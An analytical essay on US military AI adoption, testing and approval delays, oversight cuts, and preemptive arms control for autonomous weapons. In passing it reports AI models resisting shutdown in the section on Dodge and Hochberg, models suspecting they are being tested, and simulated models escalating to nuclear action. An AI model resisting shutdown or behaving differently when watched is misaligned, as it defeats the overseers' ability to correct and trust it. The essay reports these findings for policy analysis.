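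Rationing could also push people back to public chatbots. Hale (2026), in *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage*, reported that the Army reinstated limits on AI use in July 2026 after troops used up their allowance faster than expected. A soldier who reaches the limit halfway through an urgent task has much the same reason to open a public chatbot as before the portal existed.

Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* goes further and argues that approved mass use itself erodes discipline, because people tell a friendly chatbot more than they would write on a form or tell another person. That is plausible, and someone used to pasting documents into one chatbot may do the same with another. But the essay's main example of carelessness is players posting restricted military documents on a video game's forums, and approved tools didn't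 cause those leaks. A careless upload to GenAI.mil is also less dangerous than the same upload to a public site.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by comparing visits to public chatbots from its own networks before and after December 2025. It would need an anonymous survey to measure use on personal phones. The Pentagon has shown limited interest in collecting such data. After the DeepSeek episode, a letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2025) asked how many employees had connected to Chinese servers, and there seems to have been no public answer. When the Inspector General recommended a department-wide study of unapproved messaging, the responsible office agreed only to conduct a smaller assessment and include two questions in a future data request.

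### Official figures and actual use

Unsanctioned use causes official adoption figures to understate how many personnel use AI, and to overstate growth when those personnel switch to an approved tool. In a hypothetical unit of 1,000 people, 50 use an approved chatbot and another 300 use only public ones. When a new approved tool arrives, the original 50 switch to it, along with 250 of the 300 public chatbot users and 200 people who had never used AI. Official use rises from 50 to 500, a tenfold increase, while actual use rises from 350 to 550, or 57 percent.

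The Pentagon's actual numbers could contain an error of this kind, though its size is unknown. In a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey, 34 percent of professionals across industries admitted using AI tools their organization had not approved. The same share of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel would be about a million people, more than the total number who used NIPRGPT. Military networks block many sites and the penalties can be severe, so the Pentagon's share may be much lower.

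Oversight has grown more slowly than even the official figures for AI use. The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. GenAI.mil passed a million users that same month.

Organizational friction may slow oversight of browser-based AI more than it slows its use. A rival's contracts and security approvals would also be a poor guide to how its staff officers use chatbots, and this applies to China as much as to the United States. The gap between official approval and actual use is much smaller for AI that requires weapons, classified data or cooperation from other units. A captain can summarize reports with a public model without approval, but can't acquire a drone swarm or rewrite the division's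 doctrine that way, so official delays still mostly slow the adoption of these kinds of AI.

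## Whether slow adoption gives time for safety testing

AI for weapons and classified work usually has to wait for approval, sometimes for years. The wait makes a system safer only if people use the time to look for faults and someone can act on what they find. According to a RAND report that Steckler cites, test and evaluation, which does this work, accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. Testing is therefore expensive, but most of a program's money goes to other work.

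### The checks and who can stop a system

An American military AI system may have to pass up to five kinds of check.

| Check | What people look for | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Wrong answers, dangerous abilities, weaknesses an attacker could use | The company, by not releasing or selling the model |
| Security accreditation | Whether an intruder could get into the software or its network | The authorizing official, by refusing to sign |
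| Operational testing | Whether ordinary troops can fight with it | Mostly the officials who buy it, using the testers' evidence |
| Legal review | Whether troops could use the weapon within the law of war | Military or Pentagon lawyers, by finding it unlawful |
| Review under Directive 3000.09 | Whether an autonomous weapon leaves commanders enough control | Senior Pentagon officials, before development and again before fielding |

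Developers know their models best, but they usually can't test them on secret data or against an enemy's jamming. Operational testing is meant to fill that gap. US law requires field tests "under realistic combat conditions" with typical military users. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads an independent office in the Pentagon, approves the test plans for major programs and reports the results to Congress. Major programs normally have to finish these tests before full production. But the director can't forbid a purchase, so leaders can still buy a system after a bad report.

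The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to make failures of autonomous weapons less likely and less harmful. It requires senior officials to review most weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human input. They review each weapon before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

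Much military AI never goes through that last check. Maven helps people find and process targets but does not fire anything, so it probably falls outside the definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

### A nine-month approval and a three-month release cycle

Suppose approval takes nine months and the developer releases a new version every three. The testers start with version 1, and by the time they finish, version 4 is out. The force can field version 1, which is now three versions behind, or install version 4, which nobody in the military has tested. If the testers start again with version 4, they will finish when version 7 comes out.

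Fielding the old version is sometimes the right choice, because a model with known weaknesses may be safer than a more capable one with unknown weaknesses. The greater danger is that the force approves version 1 and then uses version 4 as if the approval still applied. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) addresses part of this problem by directing agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That should prevent undisclosed changes, but an official can still approve an update without retesting the system.

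The number of versions may also grow, because military programmers now use AI to write software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on the practice took effect on 8 September.

However, the testers rarely have to start from nothing, because they spend some of their nine months preparing tests that they can use again. The table uses invented numbers to show how much difference reusing tests makes, assuming the number of testers stays the same.

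| Share of the work that carries over | Time to test the next version | Newer versions out at approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 3 |
| One-third | 6 months | 2 |
| Two-thirds | 3 months | 1 |
| Eight-ninths | 1 month | 0 |

The last row matches the Pentagon's target of fielding new models within 30 days of their release. A force could meet that target without weakening its tests only if it did eight-ninths of the work before the model arrived and kept its testers. With half as many testers, the three months in the third row could become six, and the approved model would again be two versions behind.

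### What carries over to the next version

Tests designed for one version of a system carry over well to later versions. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) describes a trial in which marines inside a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon system and its sensors failed to detect them. Testers can repeat that trial on each later version in an afternoon. Test ranges with realistic jamming, photographs of camouflaged vehicles, and evaluators who know how soldiers misuse a tool also remain useful.

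Test results for one version of a system are a poor guide to later versions. The error rate can change between version 1 and version 4, and a confidence threshold that suited the old model may be wrong for the new one. THAAD, a missile-defense system that entered service in 2008, failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020.

Live trials are the hardest part of testing to repeat. If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n, provided the trials resemble real use. To show that a drone picks the wrong target less than once in a thousand flights, they would need about 3,000 flights without such an error. At ten flights a day, that would take 300 days, longer than three release cycles. A simulator could run the same number overnight, but testers need live flights to check whether the simulator is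 realistic. It therefore makes sense to spend much of the live testing on checking the simulator, which will also be used for later versions, rather than on certifying one version.

Reusable tests also become less informative when an enemy changes its camouflage or a developer trains a new model on the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has also found that new models often suspect they are being tested, so good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of good behavior in use. Testers can reduce this problem by also checking models during ordinary work.

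The Pentagon's rules only partly support this kind of testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, compared them with good practices in product development, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The policies for buying software and meeting urgent needs included some of these practices, but the policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely left them out.

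### Fire Scout and THAAD

The MQ-8C Fire Scout, the Navy's helicopter drone for surveillance and targeting, went through a long approval process that achieved little. The program began in 2011 to meet an urgent operational need. The Navy awarded a $262 million contract the next year, and the aircraft flew in 2013. The Navy cleared it for operations in 2019, after six more years of development and assessments. The fleet was grounded for months after a series of accidents in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to retire the Fire Scout and stop all testing.

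It took eight years to supply the Fire Scout for an urgent need, and the Navy gave up on the aircraft five years later. The tests caused only part of the delay, because engineers were still developing the aircraft during those six years. The accidents do not prove that the tests were useless, since there might have been more accidents without them. But the Navy got very little use from the aircraft after the long wait.

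THAAD took even longer, from a contract in 1992 to its first fielding in 2008. Trials began in 1995 and failed for years. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. Testing exposed serious faults before troops had to rely on the system, which now protects American and partner forces in the Middle East. Because faulty work has to be redone, haste also seems to have caused some of the delay.

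### Plummer's case for caution

Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official who now works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks the military's slowness may be "the only thing saving the Pentagon from its own enthusiasm". He concedes that the slowness probably comes mostly from bureaucratic inertia. His main example is the Pentomic Army of the 1950s. The Army expected tactical nuclear weapons to decide the next war, so it replaced the regiments in each division with five battle groups that could spread out to survive a nuclear attack. It also changed its command arrangements, supply system and plans for fighting.

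The nuclear weapons proved politically unusable. The battle groups were too small for a long fight and hard to direct well from their scattered command posts. According to Plummer, the episode lasted nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the missions it actually had.

Realistic exercises could have shown the Army that its battle groups were too small, but no weapons test would have shown that presidents would refuse to use nuclear weapons. The Pentomic Army is therefore better evidence against reorganizing early than for testing each weapon longer. Plummer mostly uses it that way. He wants the Pentagon to adopt AI aggressively for logistics, administration and intelligence analysis, but to delay plans to rebuild the force around it until operators know and trust the tools.

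His examples are also all revolutions that disappointed, such as Future Combat Systems, which cost tens of billions of dollars before the Army canceled it. The Royal Navy, by contrast, was too slow to exploit the aircraft carrier. History doesn't show that waiting is generally right, but it does show that being wrong about a whole force is far worse than being wrong about one tool, which is a good reason to run small experiments first.

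Plummer proposes a firmer rule for AI that helps choose or strike targets. An independent "red team", whose job is to break the system, should test it before it enters any kill chain, and standard trials should include deception, jamming and cyberattack. The time before adoption would then be used to gather evidence about the system. The red team could also stop a system by failing it, which the operational test director cannot do.

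### The case for accepting imperfect systems

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy ranks moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, argues that the strategy treats consultation and layered review as liabilities and measures success by how quickly tools reach the field rather than how reliable they are.

A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that troops who wait for a new tool keep using the old one, which also fails. If AI could find mines that people miss, a nine-month delay for testing would also lead to deaths. Some faults appear only in real use, so giving a tool to a few units early is a way of testing it. Ukraine approves some drones within two weeks partly for this reason. Steckler accepts that in a war for survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early.

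Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This trade makes sense if acquisition risk means spending money on something that turns out to be useless. But if the Pentagon takes the risk by skipping operational tests, any fault the tests would have found appears in combat instead, which raises operational risk.

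Learning from use also requires someone to notice the fault, report it and be able to withdraw the tool. A pilot can see that a cheap drone keeps losing its signal, but an analyst may never learn that software picked the wrong target, especially if the strike destroyed the evidence. The case for fast adoption is therefore much weaker for targeting software than for cheap drones or office tools.

### Fewer testers

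GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects of Hegseth's May 2025 order cutting the operational test office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. The order reduced authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of posts had risen to 45 by that September. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and promised a more lethal and efficient force.

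The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for several years. Part of this drop was harmless, because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. But the number of programs per civilian post rose from about 2.1 before the cuts to 3.8 after them, so the remaining staff probably have less time for each program.

The office's oversight is most limited in the programs the Pentagon is trying to move fastest. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual purchasing steps. The law doesn't explicitly give the office authority over these programs, and staff told the auditors that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

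Some of the losses matter particularly for AI. The office closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, though it also created new units for cyber and space. Staff reported a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, an area where limited early testing left the Switchblade drone unprepared for Ukraine. GAO found that the end of one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. A contractor manages that data, and GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository. Records of past tests are among the most useful things to carry over to the next version of a system, so even a short loss of access is a bad sign.

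GAO concluded that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO described a risk and did not identify a weapon that had already failed for this reason. But an office that examines fewer weapons will also find fewer shortfalls, so the lack of known failures is only mildly reassuring.

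The Pentagon's responsible-AI office has fallen behind as well. Oliverio reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete by April 2026. The office's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials said was partly because staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI. The rush to adopt generative AI had left staff less time to check how the department used it.

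### NSPM-11 and the overdue directive

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models rapidly and close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. It also orders standard methods for testing AI, due within 120 days, and a plan that should include an AI test range if Congress funds it. A shared range and common methods could make one-month testing realistic. Officials may keep the methods secret, so outsiders may never learn whether they met the October deadline.

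The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required yearly reviews after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version. Unless the Pentagon has issued one without announcing it, the 2023 rules still apply.

The wording of the revision matters for testing because a system outside the definition of an autonomous weapon avoids the senior review. Tan (2026) argues for tighter definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* because people still disagree about what the term covers. A broader definition, such as the one CSIS proposes, would require review of much more software. Without more reviewers, that could lengthen the queue without improving the checks.

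Congress may separately put the directive's review into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate Armed Services Committee draft that would do this and set criteria for testing. Systems would have to keep a record of how they selected targets and let operators intervene. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, so that testers could use a near miss with one version to test the next. The operational test office would have to check that systems work against "adaptive adversaries", but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

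### When waiting makes a system safer

Two hypothetical programs each take nine months to approve the same targeting software. In the first, evaluators spend five months trying to break it, the developer spends two months fixing what they find, and officials take two months to decide. In the second, the paperwork sits in queues for eight months and evaluators get one month to test. The second program could cut its queues to two months and finish six months sooner with no loss of safety. If the first program cut its five months of tests to save time, it would field software with faults that the tests could have found.

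American delays often resemble those in the second program. Letteer and Sienkiewicz found that most of the time in security approval goes into paperwork, which cutting testers does little to reduce. In July 2026, more than a year after Hegseth's order, GAO reported that some of the costliest weapons programs were still postponing milestones. The order reduced the number of testers but evidently was not enough to make weapons arrive on time.

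A program's records can show whether its delay improved safety. They should include at least one test that the system could have failed, and identify an official who could have kept it out of use if it had. If the tests found faults, the records should show what the developer changed. The next version should also take less time to test, because the evaluators can reuse their work. Without such evidence, the delay may only have postponed the first accident.

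## Whether limits can be agreed before the weapons mature

Governments could also use the time that slow adoption gives them for preemptive arms control, which means agreeing on limits before a weapon is mature or widely deployed. An armed force gives up a weapon more easily before it has built units, plans and careers around it, but diplomats have trouble defining a weapon that nobody has used. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a technology easily while it is new, but by the time they know what harm it will do, changing it has become hard.

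Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, use the history of weapons to show that early limits can fail when governments misjudge how a weapon will be used. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without breaking the rule. Maritime law required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which exposed them to attack by even lightly armed merchant ships. Lamberth and Scharre also find that states may more easily ban a weapon that their forces do not yet rely on for defense.

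### How friction moves the window

Organizational friction delays an army's dependence on a new weapon, but it also delays the accidents and battlefield experience that show what the weapon does and alarm governments enough to act. If both delays are equal, diplomats start later but have no more time to agree on limits before armies depend on the weapon. The table uses invented dates, counted from the first working version of a weapon.

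| Case | Clear evidence and alarm | Armies depend on it | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little friction | Year 4 | Year 8 | 4 years |
| Friction delays both by five years | Year 9 | Year 13 | 4 years |
| Friction delays dependence, but evidence comes from someone else's war | Year 4 | Year 13 | 9 years |
| Friction delays both, then a crisis speeds up fielding | Year 9 | Year 10 | 1 year |

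Six years of negotiation would fit only in the third row, unless the talks began before the evidence arrived.

The third row describes China's position on autonomous weapons fairly well, and the American one less exactly. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that armed forces have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Russia differs because it is fighting a major war with drones and may come to depend on autonomy much sooner. Each state therefore has its own window for agreeing to limits, and the shortest window matters most because every state in the forum has a veto.

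Militaries could come to depend on general-purpose models before the risks cause alarm. GenAI.mil spread through the Pentagon within months, and a bad staff summary leaves no physical damage for journalists to film. Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence before an army fields a system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which five language models played national decision-makers. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. Those models are now obsolete and a simulation differs from a real crisis, so the result does not predict what current models would do, but it is a reason to test them.

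Delay also hinders diplomacy because armed forces that are slow to use AI will take longer to learn its shortcomings. Lamberth and Scharre think that armed forces may refuse to limit AI because they overestimate its precision and reliability, and that experience should correct this.

### Balloons, blinding lasers and bombs in orbit

In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature." In 1967, the Outer Space Treaty banned stationing nuclear weapons in space, and in 1995 a UN-backed conference adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people.

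| Limit | How mature the weapon was | What states gave up | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons, 1899 | Balloons drifted with the wind, and nobody had flown an airplane | Almost nothing | No, it lapsed as aircraft improved |
| Nuclear weapons in space, 1967 | Both superpowers could launch heavy satellites and had set off nuclear explosions in space | A costly alternative to missiles they already had | Yes so far, though the Soviet Union found a partial way around it |
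| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes existed, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale | One narrow weapon, while keeping lasers that measure distance and guide bombs | Yes so far |

The balloon ban failed because aircraft became more useful to armies. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, had asked for the five-year limit because he thought steerable aircraft might one day hit targets accurately enough to shorten wars. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, airships and airplanes were flying, and Germany, France and Russia declined to sign. Italian airmen dropped bombs on Libya four years later. The Hague conference of 1907 also prohibited bombing "undefended" cities, but the diplomats did not foresee how little any city could do to defend itself against bombers.

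Orbiting bombs were less tempting than missiles in silos, which cost less and are always ready, because a bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile that could send a warhead part of the way around the Earth. The United States did not treat it as a violation of the Outer Space Treaty because the warhead would not complete an orbit. There is no public evidence that any state has stationed a nuclear weapon in space, but in 2024 the US government said that Russia was developing one to attack satellites, which Russia denied.

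The laser protocol dealt with the problem of definition by banning lasers based on their purpose. It prohibits those "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness but sets no limit on a laser's power. So diplomats did not have to predict how lasers would improve, and an army could still use a rangefinder that might accidentally injure someone's eyes.

The ban on the least mature of these weapons collapsed first. The two limits that held were agreed after governments could describe the weapon and had decided they could manage without it. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they are evidence that acting early is not enough.

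### What makes a limit last

Lamberth and Scharre distinguish between states wanting a limit and being able to keep it. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and the danger of provoking a war. Most governments have renounced chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but the nuclear powers keep them because they are much more useful. Limits therefore succeed most often when a weapon is not especially valuable.

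Whether states can keep a limit depends on how clear its rules are, how well they control their own forces, how many states must agree, and whether they can verify that others comply. In August 1940, German bombers went off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and both sides abandoned the restraint they had shown in bombing cities. Complete bans have usually held up better in wartime than rules with exceptions, partly because any use of a banned weapon is clearly a violation.

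Whether a limit is legally binding seems to matter less than one might expect. States have broken binding treaties, while the superpowers held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement. States observe limits mostly because they fear the other side will respond in kind if they don't. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

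The factors look quite different for the two kinds of military AI that worry people most.

| Factor | Autonomous weapons that attack people | General-purpose models in military use |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | High where jamming cuts the link to a pilot | High, and spread over many tasks |
| Horror | Strong public reaction to machines deciding whom to kill | Weak for most uses, strong for nuclear command |
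| Clarity | Poor, because autonomy comes in degrees | Very poor for a general limit, better for a single forbidden use |
| Control over one's own forces | Uncertain, since a software fault could break the rule | Weak where staff use unapproved tools |
| Number of states needed | Large, because drones are cheap | A few to limit the training of frontier models, many to limit their use |
| Verification | Hard, though inspectors can at least find the drone | Very hard |

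A broad limit on autonomous weapons or on AI in nuclear launch decisions is unlikely to last. Horror at the weapon and the simplicity of the rule helped earlier bans, and both would help a ban on machines attacking people without human approval, but the military value of these machines is rising quickly in Ukraine. Governments would give up little by promising to keep AI from deciding on nuclear launches, since few leaders want to hand over that decision, and only nine states would have to make the promise. But a rival would find it nearly impossible to check whether they were keeping it.

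### Why software is hard to count and inspect

Missile treaties worked partly because inspectors could measure physical things. Fujimoto and Benz cite two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument exists for a neural network. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside these models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts from rival countries would all accept.

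Suppose a treaty allows a country 10,000 drones but forbids software that lets them attack people without human approval. If 5 percent of the drones carried the forbidden software, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A clean inspection of missiles would stay useful for months because building new ones takes time, but the country could install the forbidden software on all 10,000 drones the night after the inspectors left. This latent capacity makes it easy to break out of an agreement. Large language models are even harder to control by counting because they are so easy to copy.

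An inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also learn how to defeat the weapon, a trade-off that Lamberth and Scharre describe by quoting Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed this idea for technology with both civilian and military uses in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They consider how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is built into armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look closely if the two uses look alike, and a close look exposes a great deal besides the forbidden weapon if the technology is everywhere. Agreement is hardest when both conditions hold, as they do with AI.

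Organizational friction helps a little with inspections, because an army that has connected AI to only a few systems has less to expose than one that runs everything through it. But friction doesn't make military software easier to distinguish from civilian software, and AI is already spreading through the civilian economy.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest several ways around these obstacles, each with a price:

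- **Continuous monitoring.** Devices on a weapon could alert inspectors to any change in its software, or manufacturers could fix the permitted code in the hardware. An innocent update on the eve of a conflict might then look like cheating.
- **Limits on what is visible.** States could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous, much as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile rather than only the nuclear-armed ones. Ukraine would have to give up a weapon it uses thousands of times a day.
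- **Rules of behavior.** Governments could agree on how autonomous ships must act near other vessels, whatever software they run. This works only where others can watch, and an update can change the behavior.
- **Limits on computing power.** These would reach AI developers more than armies, and they lose force once a trained model has spread.

The rules for ships seem the most practical, because each navy could see whether the other complied without inspecting its computers. They would not apply to targeting software like Maven.

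Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, conclude that the right time for AI arms control "may not be now", because governments are still working out what they want from the technology and negotiations are slow compared with its progress. They propose that AI researchers take a leading role in developing verification methods. In the meantime, they point to confidence-building measures, such as sharing information, which lower the risk of war without limiting any weapon. This order of work is sensible, but if good verification takes ten years to invent, armed forces may depend on the systems by then. Their concept of arms control is also very broad. One of their main examples is a situation in which any state that tries to dominate AI expects its rivals to sabotage its projects, which is a threat rather than an agreement.

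### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that also contains the protocol on blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for negotiations toward an agreement to start by 2026, and the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was the obvious place to begin.

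Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed agreeing on limits before the weapons mature. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept observers out, so much of the work took place in informal meetings. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

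The text then lost its content step by step. The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for an organization that campaigns for a treaty, but other reports describe the same outcome.

| Time | What the proposal asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or perhaps only "consider and formulate", a protocol or some other instrument |
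| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

States accepted the last version, and a group of experts will report in 2028. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats told Politico Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts. Press accounts of who blocked the mandate do not name China. In earlier rounds, China supported a ban on some fully autonomous weapons but defined them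 so narrowly that few real weapons would count.

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, viewed the result more favorably. Its foreign ministry called it a mandate to begin drafting and a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

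Most of the argument in Geneva was about legal force. If Lamberth and Scharre are right that reciprocity matters more, deleting "prohibitions and restrictions" may be the greater loss, because two rivals can hold back from a weapon without a treaty, but only if both know which weapon it is.

The result fits the idea that states resist limits on weapons they are coming to rely on, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the United States already opposed a treaty in the late 2010s, when it had few such weapons to lose. It seems to have wanted to keep the option of having them, as states usually do when a technology is uncertain.

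Time is also a problem. The laser protocol came into force almost three years after states adopted it. If states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2028 and it took as long, it would come into force in 2031, seventeen years after the talks began. Diplomacy also has organizational friction, and in this case it is worse than the Pentagon's. Some observers want to move the negotiations out of the CCW, as supporters of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions did. That would probably produce a clearer text sooner, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties.

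### What Trump and Xi have said

An agreement between the United States and China would need only two signatures. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, while the Geneva conference was meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Voice of America noted that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military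 AI*, 2026).

"Involved" is a very weak standard. An officer who approves 5,000 targets a day is involved in each decision, and so is a general who approved a whole category of targets last month. Either government could keep this promise without changing anything it now does. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle is clearer about which decision it covers, but it is just as hard to verify.

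The statements still have some value because each government has now told its officers that the leader favors human control, which gives a cautious officer something to cite. The two countries had also announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September, according to Axios. Such a channel could help even without agreed limits, for example if one side's drone malfunctioned near the other's ships.

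### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the United States should not look for a chance to agree limits before the weapons mature.

They expect China to cheat on a treaty. In their view, American courts and institutions would make the United States comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China did not. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet record on nuclear agreements.

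They also consider verification impossible. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft an online scam at noon and help design a protein in the evening, and nothing that an inspector could count would change. (Claude wrote most of the section in which this point appears, as the two disclose.)

Finally, they argue that a pause would help China catch up in advanced models and chips. They would rather deny China access to chips, manufacturing tools and cloud computing, and move as fast as possible at home.

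The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret bioweapons program after signing it. Lamberth and Scharre count the treaty among the successes of preemptive arms control, but any limit that nobody can check could be violated in the same way.

The argument is convincing against a general cap on military AI, which Lamberth and Scharre also call unworkable, but much weaker against narrow limits where each side can see whether the other complies. If China broke an agreement on how autonomous ships behave near other vessels, the US Navy would see it and could stop complying the same day. American law can make a government comply with a treaty, but the treaty can include a right to withdraw. Cheating does the most damage when the honest side has given up something it can't quickly restore, so an agreement that leaves both sides able to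 respond is less risky than Versailles was.

Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, yet their own policy relies on keeping it from China for five to ten years, which is also hard to enforce. They admit that present controls leak, and cite at least eleven Chinese organizations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. The two positions do not quite contradict each other, because denying a sale is easier than inspecting a foreign data center. But a government able to track chips well enough to deny them could also track some of what an agreement would need to count.

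The advice to go as quickly as possible is also hard to reconcile with their account of the technology. They describe a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. If such behavior matters, it would endanger the country that hurried as well as its rival. Even with an American lead, both governments would share an interest in avoiding accidents, and they could act on it without trusting each other about anything else.

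### Signs that the window is still open

The best sign that limits can still be agreed would be that armed forces could still do without the weapon. Legislators could ask whether any war plan would fail if autonomous targeting were unavailable. If several would, it is probably too late to agree limits on that use. Stanciuc notes that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Its officers will have careers and budgets tied to these weapons, so bureaucratic momentum could soon make the weapons harder to limit.

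The wording on prohibitions in Geneva will be more informative than the number of states that favor a treaty, which has long been large. If by 2028 Russia and the United States have accepted a description of even one kind of weapon that nobody should use, informal restraint becomes possible, whatever the description's legal status. Another two years of dispute over the words "elaborate" and "negotiate" would suggest that the major military powers want no limits.

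A written text between Washington and Beijing would be a modest advance on remarks to reporters, especially if it specified which decisions a human must make and how much time and information that person must have. A joint trial would be stronger evidence that the two can agree on limits. Each navy could send an autonomous ship past the other's vessels under agreed rules and see whether both sides judged the ship's behavior the same way. This would need no inspections and could happen before either fleet relied on such ships.
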